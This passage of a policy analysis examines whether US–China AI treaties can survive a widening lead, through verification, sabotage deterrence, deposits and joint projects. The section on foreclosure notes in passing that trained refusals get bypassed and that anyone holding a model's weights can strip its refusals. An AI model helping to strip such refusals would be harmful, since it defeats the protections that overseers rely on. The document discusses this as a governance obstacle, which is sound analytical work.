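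It is hard to see why the figure would stay constant, since the leader's computing power grows as well. In a variation, Gan treats a breach as decisive once the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in the first 12 months at full speed. If the leader starts cheating after *d* months of the pause, it needs

*12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12))* months

to get that far. This is 12 months at the start, 7.0 after one year and 3.9 after two. It falls below the critical window at month 12.4, so the treaty fails six and a half months earlier than in the main example.

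That date depends heavily on how large a lead would be decisive. If the leader had to make 18 months' worth of progress, the lagging state's opportunity to cheat would again be the tighter limit, and the date would return to month 18.9. If nine months' worth were enough, the treaty would fail after month 5.7. If six months' worth were enough, the treaty could not begin. Nobody has good evidence about which of these thresholds is closest to correct.

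A lagging state may also detect the leader's breach and choose not to respond. In the main example, it expects to get half of the strategic control if it restarts and races. With these payoffs, restarting is better than waiting only if it expects more than a third. A lagging state that expected 30 per cent would get a payoff of 0.52 by racing and 0.6 by waiting, so it would wait. The leader could foresee this, and no amount of monitoring would deter it, because better inspection does not stop retaliation from weakening as the gap widens.

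The model may overestimate the danger from the lagging state. Gan simulated a case in which the lagging state cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months before restarting. The lagging state overtakes the leader, but then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace. The leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The breach is decisive only if the lagging state can exploit its temporary lead before then.

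### The inputs behind the dates

These dates are not forecasts. Gan took the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the speed of AI progress from judgements in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The cost of monitoring was also chosen. In the model, the response window must shrink if computing power grows while research stands still, but it could become too short in almost any month.

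For the treaty to hold, both states must fear a race enough to want it, but not so much that neither would respond to a breach. The scenario's risks are much more extreme than those in the main example, with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race and 2.3 per cent under a 36-month pause. A race would then be worth −0.2 to each state, so a leader that discovered a breach would rather keep waiting. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the treaty holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development by the leader alone carries a 25 per cent risk instead of the scenario's 75 per cent, both states gain so little from the pause that the treaty lasts only until month 0.1.

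The model also leaves out false alarms. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a breach and setting off a race, compliance is worth 2.35 instead of 2.5, the critical window rises to 9.8 months, and the treaty fails around month 8.

*Agreements Have a Clock* is a single-author working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Gan used AI software to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and reports checking all the output. A reader can verify the two monitoring limits by hand, but the catch-up times depend on the simulation.

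### When inspection reveals too much

The monitoring cost in Gan's model covers only resources, but inspection can also expose a state's secrets. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this risk is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

In one model of arms control, one state could arm secretly and another wants to prevent it. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must be good enough to deter the first state from cheating. But inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. The security requirement is therefore that monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the treaty. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the two states cannot make a deal that depends on inspection.

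Suppose a treaty is worth 6 to the inspecting state and a war is worth 4. Satellites alone would detect a breach 30 per cent of the time, but deterring the inspected state from cheating requires 60 per cent. If every extra ten points of detection also reveals military information worth 0.5 to the inspecting state in a war, inspections that reach 60 per cent raise the value of war to 5.5, and the treaty holds. If that information is worth 0.8 instead, war becomes worth 6.4 and the inspecting state attacks. In this second case, the inspected state could safely allow detection to rise only to 55 per cent, which is below the level needed for deterrence.

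Coe and Vaynman also show that, without this side effect, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state would lose nothing by allowing inspections. Secrecy about weapons therefore causes arms races only when the inspecting state cannot commit to not misusing what it learns. Inspections meant to make one state's promise credible may thus require a promise from the other state that is just as hard to believe.

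Cases from three periods support the argument. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. It did so even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count from outside. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each side could monitor by itself, and they agreed to inspections only when these seemed unlikely to reveal much else.

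Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Because they chose important cases, their study shows that the problem has been common where the stakes were high, but not how often it was the decisive obstacle.

Their theory suggests that AI will be hard to inspect. The conflict is worse when the restricted activity is small, looks like civilian work or takes place beside other secrets, and AI research can meet all three conditions. A state with more secrets also has more to lose from each inspection. If the leader is inspected, inspectors might learn its research methods as well as its military secrets. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the lagging state copies the leader lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Leaks through inspection would shorten the catch-up time, so monitoring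 could reduce the time it is supposed to protect.

### What inspectors could verify in 2026

Advanced AI runs on large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to monitor than ideas. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides chip control into keeping declared chips from forbidden uses, tracking newly made chips and finding hidden ones. It compares eight sets of proposals and concludes that finding hidden chips would fail first as breaches require less computing power.

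Declared chips are the easiest to control. Inspectors could watch data centres with tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If doubts remained, they could cut the power. New chips are also fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits.

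Inspectors would still need to know that a registered chip is genuine. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart a random sample of finished devices. If an attacker slipped 1,000 altered devices into production and inspectors tested one in every thousand devices, they would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of the altered ones.

Smaller hidden data centres are harder to find. The standard unit of size is the computing power of one H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022.

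| Size, in H100-equivalents | Approximate power use | What an observer could see from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The boundary at 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on one open study, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but the study assumed that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors could not fully rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a nation actively concealed them.

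Sales records give a rough limit on how much a state could be hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Tracing a chip to its owner does not establish where it is, however. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres, which excluded small sites, had located only about 15 per cent of the chips.

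Whether a hidden site matters depends on what the treaty forbids. Proposed bans on training AI set limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a site with 10,000 of them would pass the lowest of these limits in about three days and the highest in about eight years. A site with 100,000 would pass the highest in nine or ten months. As researchers find ways to train equally capable systems with less computing power, a treaty would have to lower its limit, and smaller sites would begin to matter.

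Counting chips can still lengthen the response window. Gan's calculations assume that a cheating state can use its whole programme, which would be difficult to hide. If a leader could conceal only a quarter of its computing power, its secret research would run at half speed. When the power of 2 in the formula above is divided by 0.5 to account for this, a breach at the start of the pause would take 19 months to become decisive, instead of 12. The lagging state's window would stay above the critical length until about month 24, instead of month 12.4.

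Some possible hiding places have received little study. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could train advanced AI in data centres on the seabed and whether heat, sound or images would reveal them. It is still unclear whether anyone could build such a site at the necessary scale.

Research that needs few chips is harder still to verify, because inspectors have to watch people and organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to look for secret projects, monitor high-risk organisations and check how declared chips are used. It ranks them by informal judgements of cost and benefit, so the list suggests methods governments might test but is not evidence that they work.

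Koopmanschap and Barten consider only what is technically possible. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's inspections, or what either would do after finding a breach. Discovering a breach helps only if a government believes the evidence and acts on it before the response window closes.

### Comparing agreements by the head start they allow

Two treaties with equally good inspectors can differ in how much a cheat gains before its rival catches up. Aarne and Petrie's test, described earlier, represents this head start as the cheat's chance of winning the race, which has to stay below 74 per cent on the values they consider reasonable.

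Two kinds of agreement could rely on chips with a built-in security processor. Under the first, the chips only report the work they have done, and each state remains free to leave. If one state cheats and its rival notices, the rival can resume its own work at once, so the cheat's chance of winning stays close to 50 per cent. Under the second, the chips block forbidden work, and no state can change the rules alone.

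The second agreement may give a successful cheat a larger head start, even though it seems stricter. A state that secretly found a way around the restrictions could use all its chips while its rival's remained locked. If this raised its chance of winning to 85 per cent, breaking the agreement would be worth 1.15, compared with 1 for complying. Breaking the reporting agreement, with a 55 per cent chance of winning, would be worth only 0.74.

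Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, provided it reduced the dangers of AI. But each state would keep a large stock of unrestricted chips, which it could turn to forbidden work as soon as the agreement broke down. Automatic limits would also be better if a cheat could gain a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. With nearly continuous monitoring, the cheat might have to do so within hours, which Aarne and Petrie considered implausible in 2025.

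The comparison starts from two equally matched states, but a leader begins with better odds. If the leader already had a 70 per cent chance of winning, a breach that added only five points would take it past the 74 per cent limit. The same breach would take an equal rival from 50 to 55 per cent, well within the limit. Monitoring therefore has to detect smaller violations, and sooner, in a treaty with a leader than in a treaty between equals.

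## Making a breach costly or impossible

Detecting a breach in time helps only if the lagging state can then respond in a way the leader wants to avoid. It can threaten to resume racing, but that threat weakens as the gap widens. A treaty that has to last therefore needs penalties that don't depend on the lagging state's position in the race, or physical arrangements that prevent the leader from breaching.

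### What nuclear weapons still protect

A state with nuclear weapons can destroy a leader's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that advanced AI is unlikely to change this. To escape retaliation, the leader would have to destroy nearly every weapon in a single strike, or stop nearly every weapon that survived.

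A disarming strike has to succeed against many separate targets at once, and nobody can rehearse it. If the lagging state has ten missile submarines at sea and the leader has an independent 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one, at least one submarine survives about 40 per cent of the time. The lagging state can worsen the leader's odds with decoys and mobile launchers, and by cutting its own command computers off from outside networks. It could counter missile defences with missiles that change course, or with bombs hidden near the leader's cities in advance. Fearon cites another such weapon, Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield can stop.

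A lagging state could take most of these steps without matching the leader in AI, but they take time and money, and some would themselves be dangerous. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that governments act on what they believe about a technology. A state that wrongly feared losing its deterrent might still strike early.

The threat of nuclear retaliation also protects a lagging state less than the destructiveness of the weapons suggests. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of escalation. The side that cares more about the outcome can bid higher. A leading state that tried to conquer the lagging one would probably lose, because its opponent would be bidding for survival. If the leading state merely stopped transferring a fifth of the benefit, it would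 gain about as much as its partner lost, and few governments would risk their cities over that amount. North Korea's nuclear weapons protect it from invasion but have not brought it the reactors that the United States promised in 1994.

### Sabotage of AI projects

Sabotage is less drastic than nuclear war, so a state can credibly threaten it over smaller matters. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence by sabotage called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state would expect its rivals to disable any AI project that might let it dominate them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a regime may be the default. It describes escalation from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

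The threat of sabotage deters a breach better if the leader stands to lose more than the project itself. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a state whose project is sabotaged ends up about as well off as if it had given the project up. Suppose the leader loses 1 if a forbidden project fails and gains a net 10 if it succeeds. If rivals can only stop the project, they have to do so at least 91 per cent of the time to deter the leader. If they also inflict damage worth 9 elsewhere, 50 per cent is enough. But attacks on power stations or ports would bring the two states much closer to war.

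*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from MIRI, a research institute that wants states to halt the development of superintelligence, similarly predicts that sabotage will delay projects without stopping them, because developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. The essay also reports that players in two tabletop exercises often had the United States and China sabotage each other, and both carried on more slowly. This is thin evidence, as the essay acknowledges. If sabotage does only delay projects, a lagging state that could delay the leader by three months every year would still leave it advancing at three-quarters of its normal speed.

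Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that sabotage can be useful without being decisive, because it makes a bid for dominance harder and a rival that continues despite it reveals its intentions. They also think AI projects are easy to sabotage for now, since data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily and most laboratories have lax security.

The sharper dispute is about how states would know when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fully automated AI research as the line that no state may cross. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it might take days or weeks. MIRI points out that AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja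 reply that a vague line can still deter. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to draw a nuclear response, yet no rival has tested that threshold by bringing down its power grid.

Even a vague line is of little use if nobody can see a rival approaching it, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* stresses. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspection. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. He and Oscar Delaney argue that states could not retaliate as reliably or tell as easily who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer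 that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or attribution, since a rival disables the project before it succeeds and the risk of sabotage deters a state no matter who would carry it out.

A widening gap probably weakens sabotage, and the lagging state would lose its safest forms of sabotage first. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that developers cannot protect themselves in the near term without losing time in the race, but a leader far ahead can lose that time and stay ahead. Better AI may also help it find flaws in its own software before its rival does. Missiles would still work against a data centre, though an open attack on a nuclear-armed leader could start the war that the treaty was meant to prevent.

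A treaty could slow this down by limiting the defences around data centres, much as the ABM Treaty limited defences against missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* already recommends that states not protect their projects in ways that would look like a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead want a more resilient AI industry, so that an attacker would gain less by striking it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war. Resilience should make a panicked first strike less likely. But it would also remove one of the few penalties that the lagging state could impose by itself, so a treaty that relied on resilience would need another penalty.

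### Supplies that the leader cannot yet replace

A lagging state can also withhold something the leader needs. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced broad tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, and makers of cars, missiles and chipmaking machines need the magnets. In May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week.

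By July, the United States had lifted new restrictions on sales of chip-design software to China and agreed to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 AI chip there. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the chip decision was part of the deal over magnets. In October, China added five more metals to its export controls and said it would decide case by case on exports for the most advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. Trump and Xi then met in South Korea, and China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April licences in place. In return, the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

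China, which lags in AI, therefore won a concession on AI chips within about three months. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the sale, and some American officials favored it because they wanted to keep Chinese firms dependent on American chips. Still, few recent cases show a lagging state changing a leader's technology policy so quickly.

This kind of leverage weakens with use, because customers look for other suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company planned to open a second magnet plant in 2028. Japan had a similar shock in 2010, when Chinese shipments stopped for about two months. Over the following decade it reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60, so even a rich and worried customer needs many years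 to reduce its dependence.

A lead in AI does not by itself reduce the leading nation's need for magnets. AI may help it find substitutes, but Fearon's chapter contains a reason to expect delay here too. Turning a design into factories still takes thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another.

In the treaty that failed at date 3, the leader gained 0.15 from its breach and lost only 0.08 to retaliation. If the lagging state could also cut off a supply, and the leader would lose 0.05 in each period without it, a two-period cutoff would add 0.09 to the leader's losses, enough to keep it in the treaty. A stockpile that covered the first period would reduce the added loss to 0.04, and the leader would again gain by breaching. Once the other forms of retaliation no longer harm the leader, the cutoff has to last four periods to deter a breach. A lagging state that relies on such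 a supply should therefore watch the leader's stockpiles and new mines as closely as its laboratories.

### Promises that cost the leader something

Patell and Guest start with the case in which the lagging state can no longer punish or prevent a breach by its own means. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that, after gaining a decisive strategic advantage, it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival.

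A leading nation's promise faces two obstacles. The power-shift problem is that the promise must still bind the nation after it has become much stronger. A financial penalty that matters to the United States today may be trivial once AI has multiplied its economy. The type-shift problem is that what the nation wants may change, either through an election or as a result of gaining power.

A leader can back a promise with four kinds of cost, which Patell and Guest take from work by Kai Quek.

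| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | If the leader keeps its word | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | It pays nothing | A public promise that voters would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk cost | At once | The money is gone | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | It still pays | The upkeep of a base abroad |
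| Reducible cost | At once | It recovers some or all of the cost | A deposit that a third party holds |

In their model, the leader first chooses a signal, and the lagging state then decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does not, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. A restrained leader would gain nothing by exploiting it. Suppose that an aggressive leader would gain 2, the long-run value of the lagging state's one-fifth share of the benefit in the running example, and that a preventive war would cost each side 1.

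A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 1 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would accept up to 3, because it can then also take the 2, so it will copy any sacrifice a restrained leader would make. Costs spread over installments fail for the same reason.

Tying hands could work if the penalty for breaking the promise were at least 2, but it would be hard to find someone to impose it. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Foreign governments would have little leverage over a leading nation that no longer needed them.

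A deposit avoids both difficulties because it doesn't require voters or rivals to act. In the basic model, it changes what an aggressive leader would choose, though it does not reveal the leader's motives. The deposit, *m*, must be at least *V_D*, the value of dominance to such a leader. Here the minimum deposit is 2, equal to two years of the entire benefit or ten years of payments to the lagging state.

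That figure holds only if the yearly benefit does not grow. If AI later triples the benefit, the lagging state's fifth would be worth 6, and an aggressive leader would forfeit a deposit of 2 to take it. If the leader also had an even chance of recovering the deposit by force, the deposit would have to be 12 to deter a breach.

A restrained leader may later become aggressive. Suppose the lagging state would suffer a loss of 5 if dominated, because it would lose its independence as well as its payments. In the model, it will refrain from attacking a leader it believes to be restrained only if the chance that this leader turns aggressive is at most the loss from war divided by the loss from domination, here 1/5. This limit matters most when reassurance depends on the leader's motives. A deposit of 2 would also deter a leader that became aggressive later, unless its new officials valued dominance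 at more than 2.

The 20 per cent limit also explains why weak measures might sometimes be enough. Suppose the lagging state thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 per cent chance that the leader would then get it, and a 60 per cent chance that the leader would abuse it. The product is about a 25 per cent chance of domination, which is above the limit, so the lagging state attacks. If the leader can lower its estimate of the chance of abuse to 45 per cent, the product falls to about 19 per cent and there is no war.

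Patell and Guest suggest steps the United States could take soon, such as conducting regular diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress closer oversight of secret weapons programmes and the use of force. Oversight laws would need careful drafting. A 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat by members of the armed forces that lasts more than a week, but a first strike with AI-designed weapons might last an hour and involve no soldiers. Patell and Guest think no single step would be enough and some could backfire, since a rival may take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that such weapons are on the way.

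### Leaving a deposit in other hands

Someone has to hold the deposit and decide when to give it back. If the holder returns it on a fixed date, an aggressive leader can wait for that date and then act. Patell and Guest suggest that the leader could permanently keep some of its AI chips in a country it has little control over, and use them remotely for ordinary work. The host could seize or destroy the chips after a breach. To save them, the leader would have to strike the host and the lagging state at the same time.

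But chips lose their value quickly. If the leader placed a quarter of its computing power abroad and its total then doubled every six months, as Gan assumes in his model of a pause, the same chips would make up less than 2 per cent of the total after two years. The treaty would therefore have to specify the share of the leader's computing power to be held abroad, instead of a number of chips.

Patell and Guest regard escrow as largely untried for this purpose. The closest precedent may be the agreement that freed the American hostages in Tehran in January 1981. The United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England that Algeria controlled, and Algeria released the money after the hostages had left Iran. Iran also had to keep a separate account in the Netherlands to pay the awards that American claimants won at a tribunal. That account started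 with $1 billion, and Iran had to refill it whenever the balance fell below $500 million. The simultaneous exchange worked, but Iran stopped refilling the account after about a decade, and in 2000 the tribunal ruled that it had broken the agreement. A deposit that has to grow with the leader's wealth would depend on a similar duty, and the leader would be much harder to pressure than Iran was.

Even a large forfeit may not prevent a breach. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it held about $300 billion of its reserves, equal to about a sixth of its yearly output, where Western governments could freeze them, and they did so within days. Russia may not have expected to lose the money, and a treaty could remove that doubt by stating the forfeit in advance. It may also have thought the war was worth the loss.

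### Taking the option away

A foreclosure guarantee needs no penalty because it makes the breach impossible. The United States could build AI systems without the abilities most likely to bring dominance, such as designing new weapons, or it could train them to refuse such work no matter who asks. The first is hard because those abilities may emerge on their own as systems become more capable in general. The second is hard because users keep finding ways around trained refusals, and anyone who holds a model's internal parameters, as the leader would, can remove its refusals cheaply.

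Patell and Guest describe three further obstacles. Rivals would need proof that every AI system they know about lacks the forbidden abilities. They would also need proof that no other systems exist, which requires tracking computing power across the whole country. Finally, harmless-looking research can produce something decisive. An AI system that only improved materials or sensors might still help the leader find an enemy's submarines, and a ban wide enough to rule this out would also rule out much valuable science.

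The remaining obstacle is that AI systems help to build their successors. Each system would have to refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same guarantee. If each generation had a 90% chance of passing the guarantee on correctly, it would more likely than not be lost by the seventh. A reliable method would also be risky, because a limit that nobody can remove is dangerous if its designers made a mistake.

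Limits in hardware might last longer, since a chip cannot change its own design, but they raise the question of who designs the lock. A government may suspect that a rival's security processor contains a hidden weakness, just as many cryptographers suspected two encryption standards influenced by the US National Security Agency. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could make its own security processor and every chip could carry both. If the two gave different results, the chip would lock. This might raise the cost of the security parts from about 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. Alternatively, each side could build the tamper-proof casing for the other's chips. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may need several years of work. Even then, the lock would bind the leader only as long as it could not secretly make enough chips without the lock.

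Weapons could also have built-in limits. In the 1980s, Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the leader's arsenal and neither side could fool them. The leader would want to fake an attack to unlock them, and its rival would want to hide a real one to keep them locked. A missile that disables itself outside a permitted area is simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. Locks that stop officers from firing nuclear weapons without authorisation are only a partial precedent, because the government that owns the weapons also controls the locks.

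Under automatic degradation, some of the leader's own assets, such as military data centres, would lock or destroy themselves if sensors detected a first strike by the leader. Patell and Guest compare this with the automatic return of UN sanctions under the Iran nuclear deal. If the mechanism misfired once in 20 years on average and destroyed assets worth 2 each time, an honest leader would lose an average of 0.1 a year, half of what it pays the lagging state. A rival would also have reason to trigger it on purpose. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept escrow, shields or automatic degradation today, and they doubt that it clearly should.

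### Who could enforce a treaty against the strongest state?

Outside guarantors have a good record when they are stronger than both parties. The political scientist Barbara Walter studied civil wars between 1940 and 1990 and found that opponents rarely reached a lasting settlement unless an outside power guaranteed it. No outside power is stronger than the United States or China, and a coalition could help only before the leader gained a decisive strategic advantage.

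Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, writes in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that a coalition could punish a state that broke agreed safety standards by imposing tariffs, restricting financial transactions, revoking visas or stopping trade altogether. If the breach created a clear and imminent danger, the coalition could threaten military action. He distinguishes this from a preventive strike because the coalition would be enforcing a standard that everyone knew beforehand.

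If the United States led, the coalition with the most leverage over it would consist largely of its own allies. Dutch, Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean companies supply machines, chips and memory that the American AI industry could not soon replace. But their governments rely on American protection, and the companies would lose their best customer if they cut off supplies. Like the treaty's parties, a guarantor will do its part only if it gains more from enforcing the treaty than from ignoring a breach. The leader can offer each member of a coalition a private exemption, while the lagging state has less to offer them.

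A guarantor may keep its word and still fail to protect the country it guaranteed. The great powers, Prussia among them, guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839. When Germany invaded in 1914, Britain went to war, partly because a German army on the Channel coast would have threatened Britain itself. The guarantee neither prevented the invasion nor spared Belgium four years of occupation.

Outside countries can probably help more by holding a deposit from the leader than by using military force. A country that already has the leader's money or chips on its soil can penalize a breach by keeping them. It doesn't need a coalition to do this, but it must be able to withstand the leader's retaliation.

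### What joint control changes

Two states that run a single AI project together receive its results at the same time, so neither has to trust the other to hand them over later. To breach the agreement, a state would have to seize the shared facilities or start a secret project alongside the joint one. If the partnership broke up, both would leave with similar knowledge and so start the race that followed roughly level. On Aarne and Petrie's figures, a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning that race gains by breaking an agreement. For a state with an even chance, breaking it is worth only 0.68, compared with 1 for complying.

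The same figures explain why a leader might refuse to join. If it pools its research, it gives up the lead that makes going alone worthwhile. It has more reason to join while its lead is small, or if it fears the technology enough.

The United States made an offer of this kind in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, with penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first and refused to give up its veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

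Joint projects last better when each partner supplies something the other lacks. On the International Space Station, the American side provides much of the electricity and the Russian side has done most of the work to keep the station in orbit. The two countries kept running it together after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and after the full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But the dependence has become less equal, and as with rare earths, the bond weakens as the stronger partner finds replacements. The United States relied on Russian spacecraft to carry its astronauts from 2011 until 2020, when the American company SpaceX began carrying them. In 2022 an American cargo ship also raised the station's orbit.

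An AI project could copy the arrangement by placing its chips in a third country and requiring keys from both governments to run them, but its staff would still carry their knowledge home. Urenco, a uranium enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded in the early 1970s, lost its centrifuge designs when A. Q. Khan, an employee of a Dutch subcontractor, took them to Pakistan. In a joint AI project, the partner with more computing power at home could make better use of what both had learned. Joint control would therefore also require limits on computing power outside the project and inspectors to check them.

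### Comparing the penalties

| Penalty or limit | Size | Durability as the gap widens | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation | Enormous, but hard to believe unless survival is at stake | Probably high | Exists |
| Sabotage | Mostly delay, unless attacks spread beyond AI | Covert methods weaken as the leader improves its defences | States have the means, but nobody knows how well they would work |
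| Cutting off supplies | Moderate, and felt within weeks | Lasts until the leader has stockpiles or other suppliers | China used it in 2025 |
| Public promises and domestic oversight | Small | Low | Available now |
| A deposit abroad | Whatever the parties agree | High only if it grows with the leader's wealth and the holder can keep it | Possible for money, untried for chips |
| Sanctions by a coalition | Large if the leader's main suppliers join | Falls as the leader needs them less | The tools exist, but no coalition does |
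| A joint project | Removes most of the head start a breach would bring | Lasts while neither partner can replace the other | No rival states run one for advanced AI |
| Limits built into AI systems or chips | Would prevent the breach | High if they also cover successors and secret systems | Needs years of technical work |
| Active shields and automatic degradation | Could prevent a first strike or make it very costly | High if nobody can deceive or bypass them | Speculative |

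## Applying the tests to proposed AI agreements

Some of the inspections and penalties described so far appear in proposals for an agreement between the United States and China. Three proposals differ enough to compare: a managed slowdown with a planned restart, an open-ended halt, and an agreement on what AI may be used for. In all three, the United States is the leader and China is the lagging state.

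### What the two states would give up

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, presents its recommendation as a year-by-year scenario. In the scenario, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, pause development in 2035 once AI systems match the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Until the pause, companies in both countries keep developing AI under a shared ceiling on capability, which the two governments raise together. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The governments would control sales of new AI chips, trace existing chips and move nearly all of those into data centres that the other side can inspect.

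The United States would give up most of its lead. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the otherwise sympathetic research group Forethought, puts the United States' starting share of the world's AI computing power at 80 per cent and China's at 8 per cent. By 2040 the United States would hold 35 per cent and China 20 per cent. Companies would also have to publish their new research methods, so China would catch up on those too.

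China would give up its chance of overtaking in secret, and both countries would give up secure control of their chips. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could quickly destroy them, and China's would be in Canada. Each side's chips would also stop working unless the other side kept sending encrypted permission. The plan's name for this threat is mutually assured compute destruction.

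In the scenario, if both governments are confident in 2040 that the most advanced AI systems are safe, they give those systems the final say over decisions such as nuclear launches. Human leaders continue to run ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, though Alexander would wait until 2100 if the systems advised it.

MIRI proposed the halt treaty in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which responds to questions from members of Congress and others about what legislation would help. The latest version is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the ban harder to verify. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would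 have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using today's AI systems.

The November 2025 report of the same name accepts that the United States would lose its technological lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. China would stop trying to catch up. The treaty would have no fixed end date and would last until superintelligence can be developed safely.

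In a much weaker kind of agreement, states decide before a system enters service what it may be used for, but do not restrict its development. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, suggests building on this with an official dialogue about other military uses. The oral understanding of November 2026 on major military operations is a partial step in that direction. Under both commitments, each state gives up an option it has little wish to use yet. Neither commitment has an end date or legal force, so either government could drop it without notice.

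| Question | Plan A | Halt treaty | Agreement on permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gap widen? | No, it narrows, at least in AI | Probably not, unless one side continues its research in secret | Yes, as fast as it would with no agreement |
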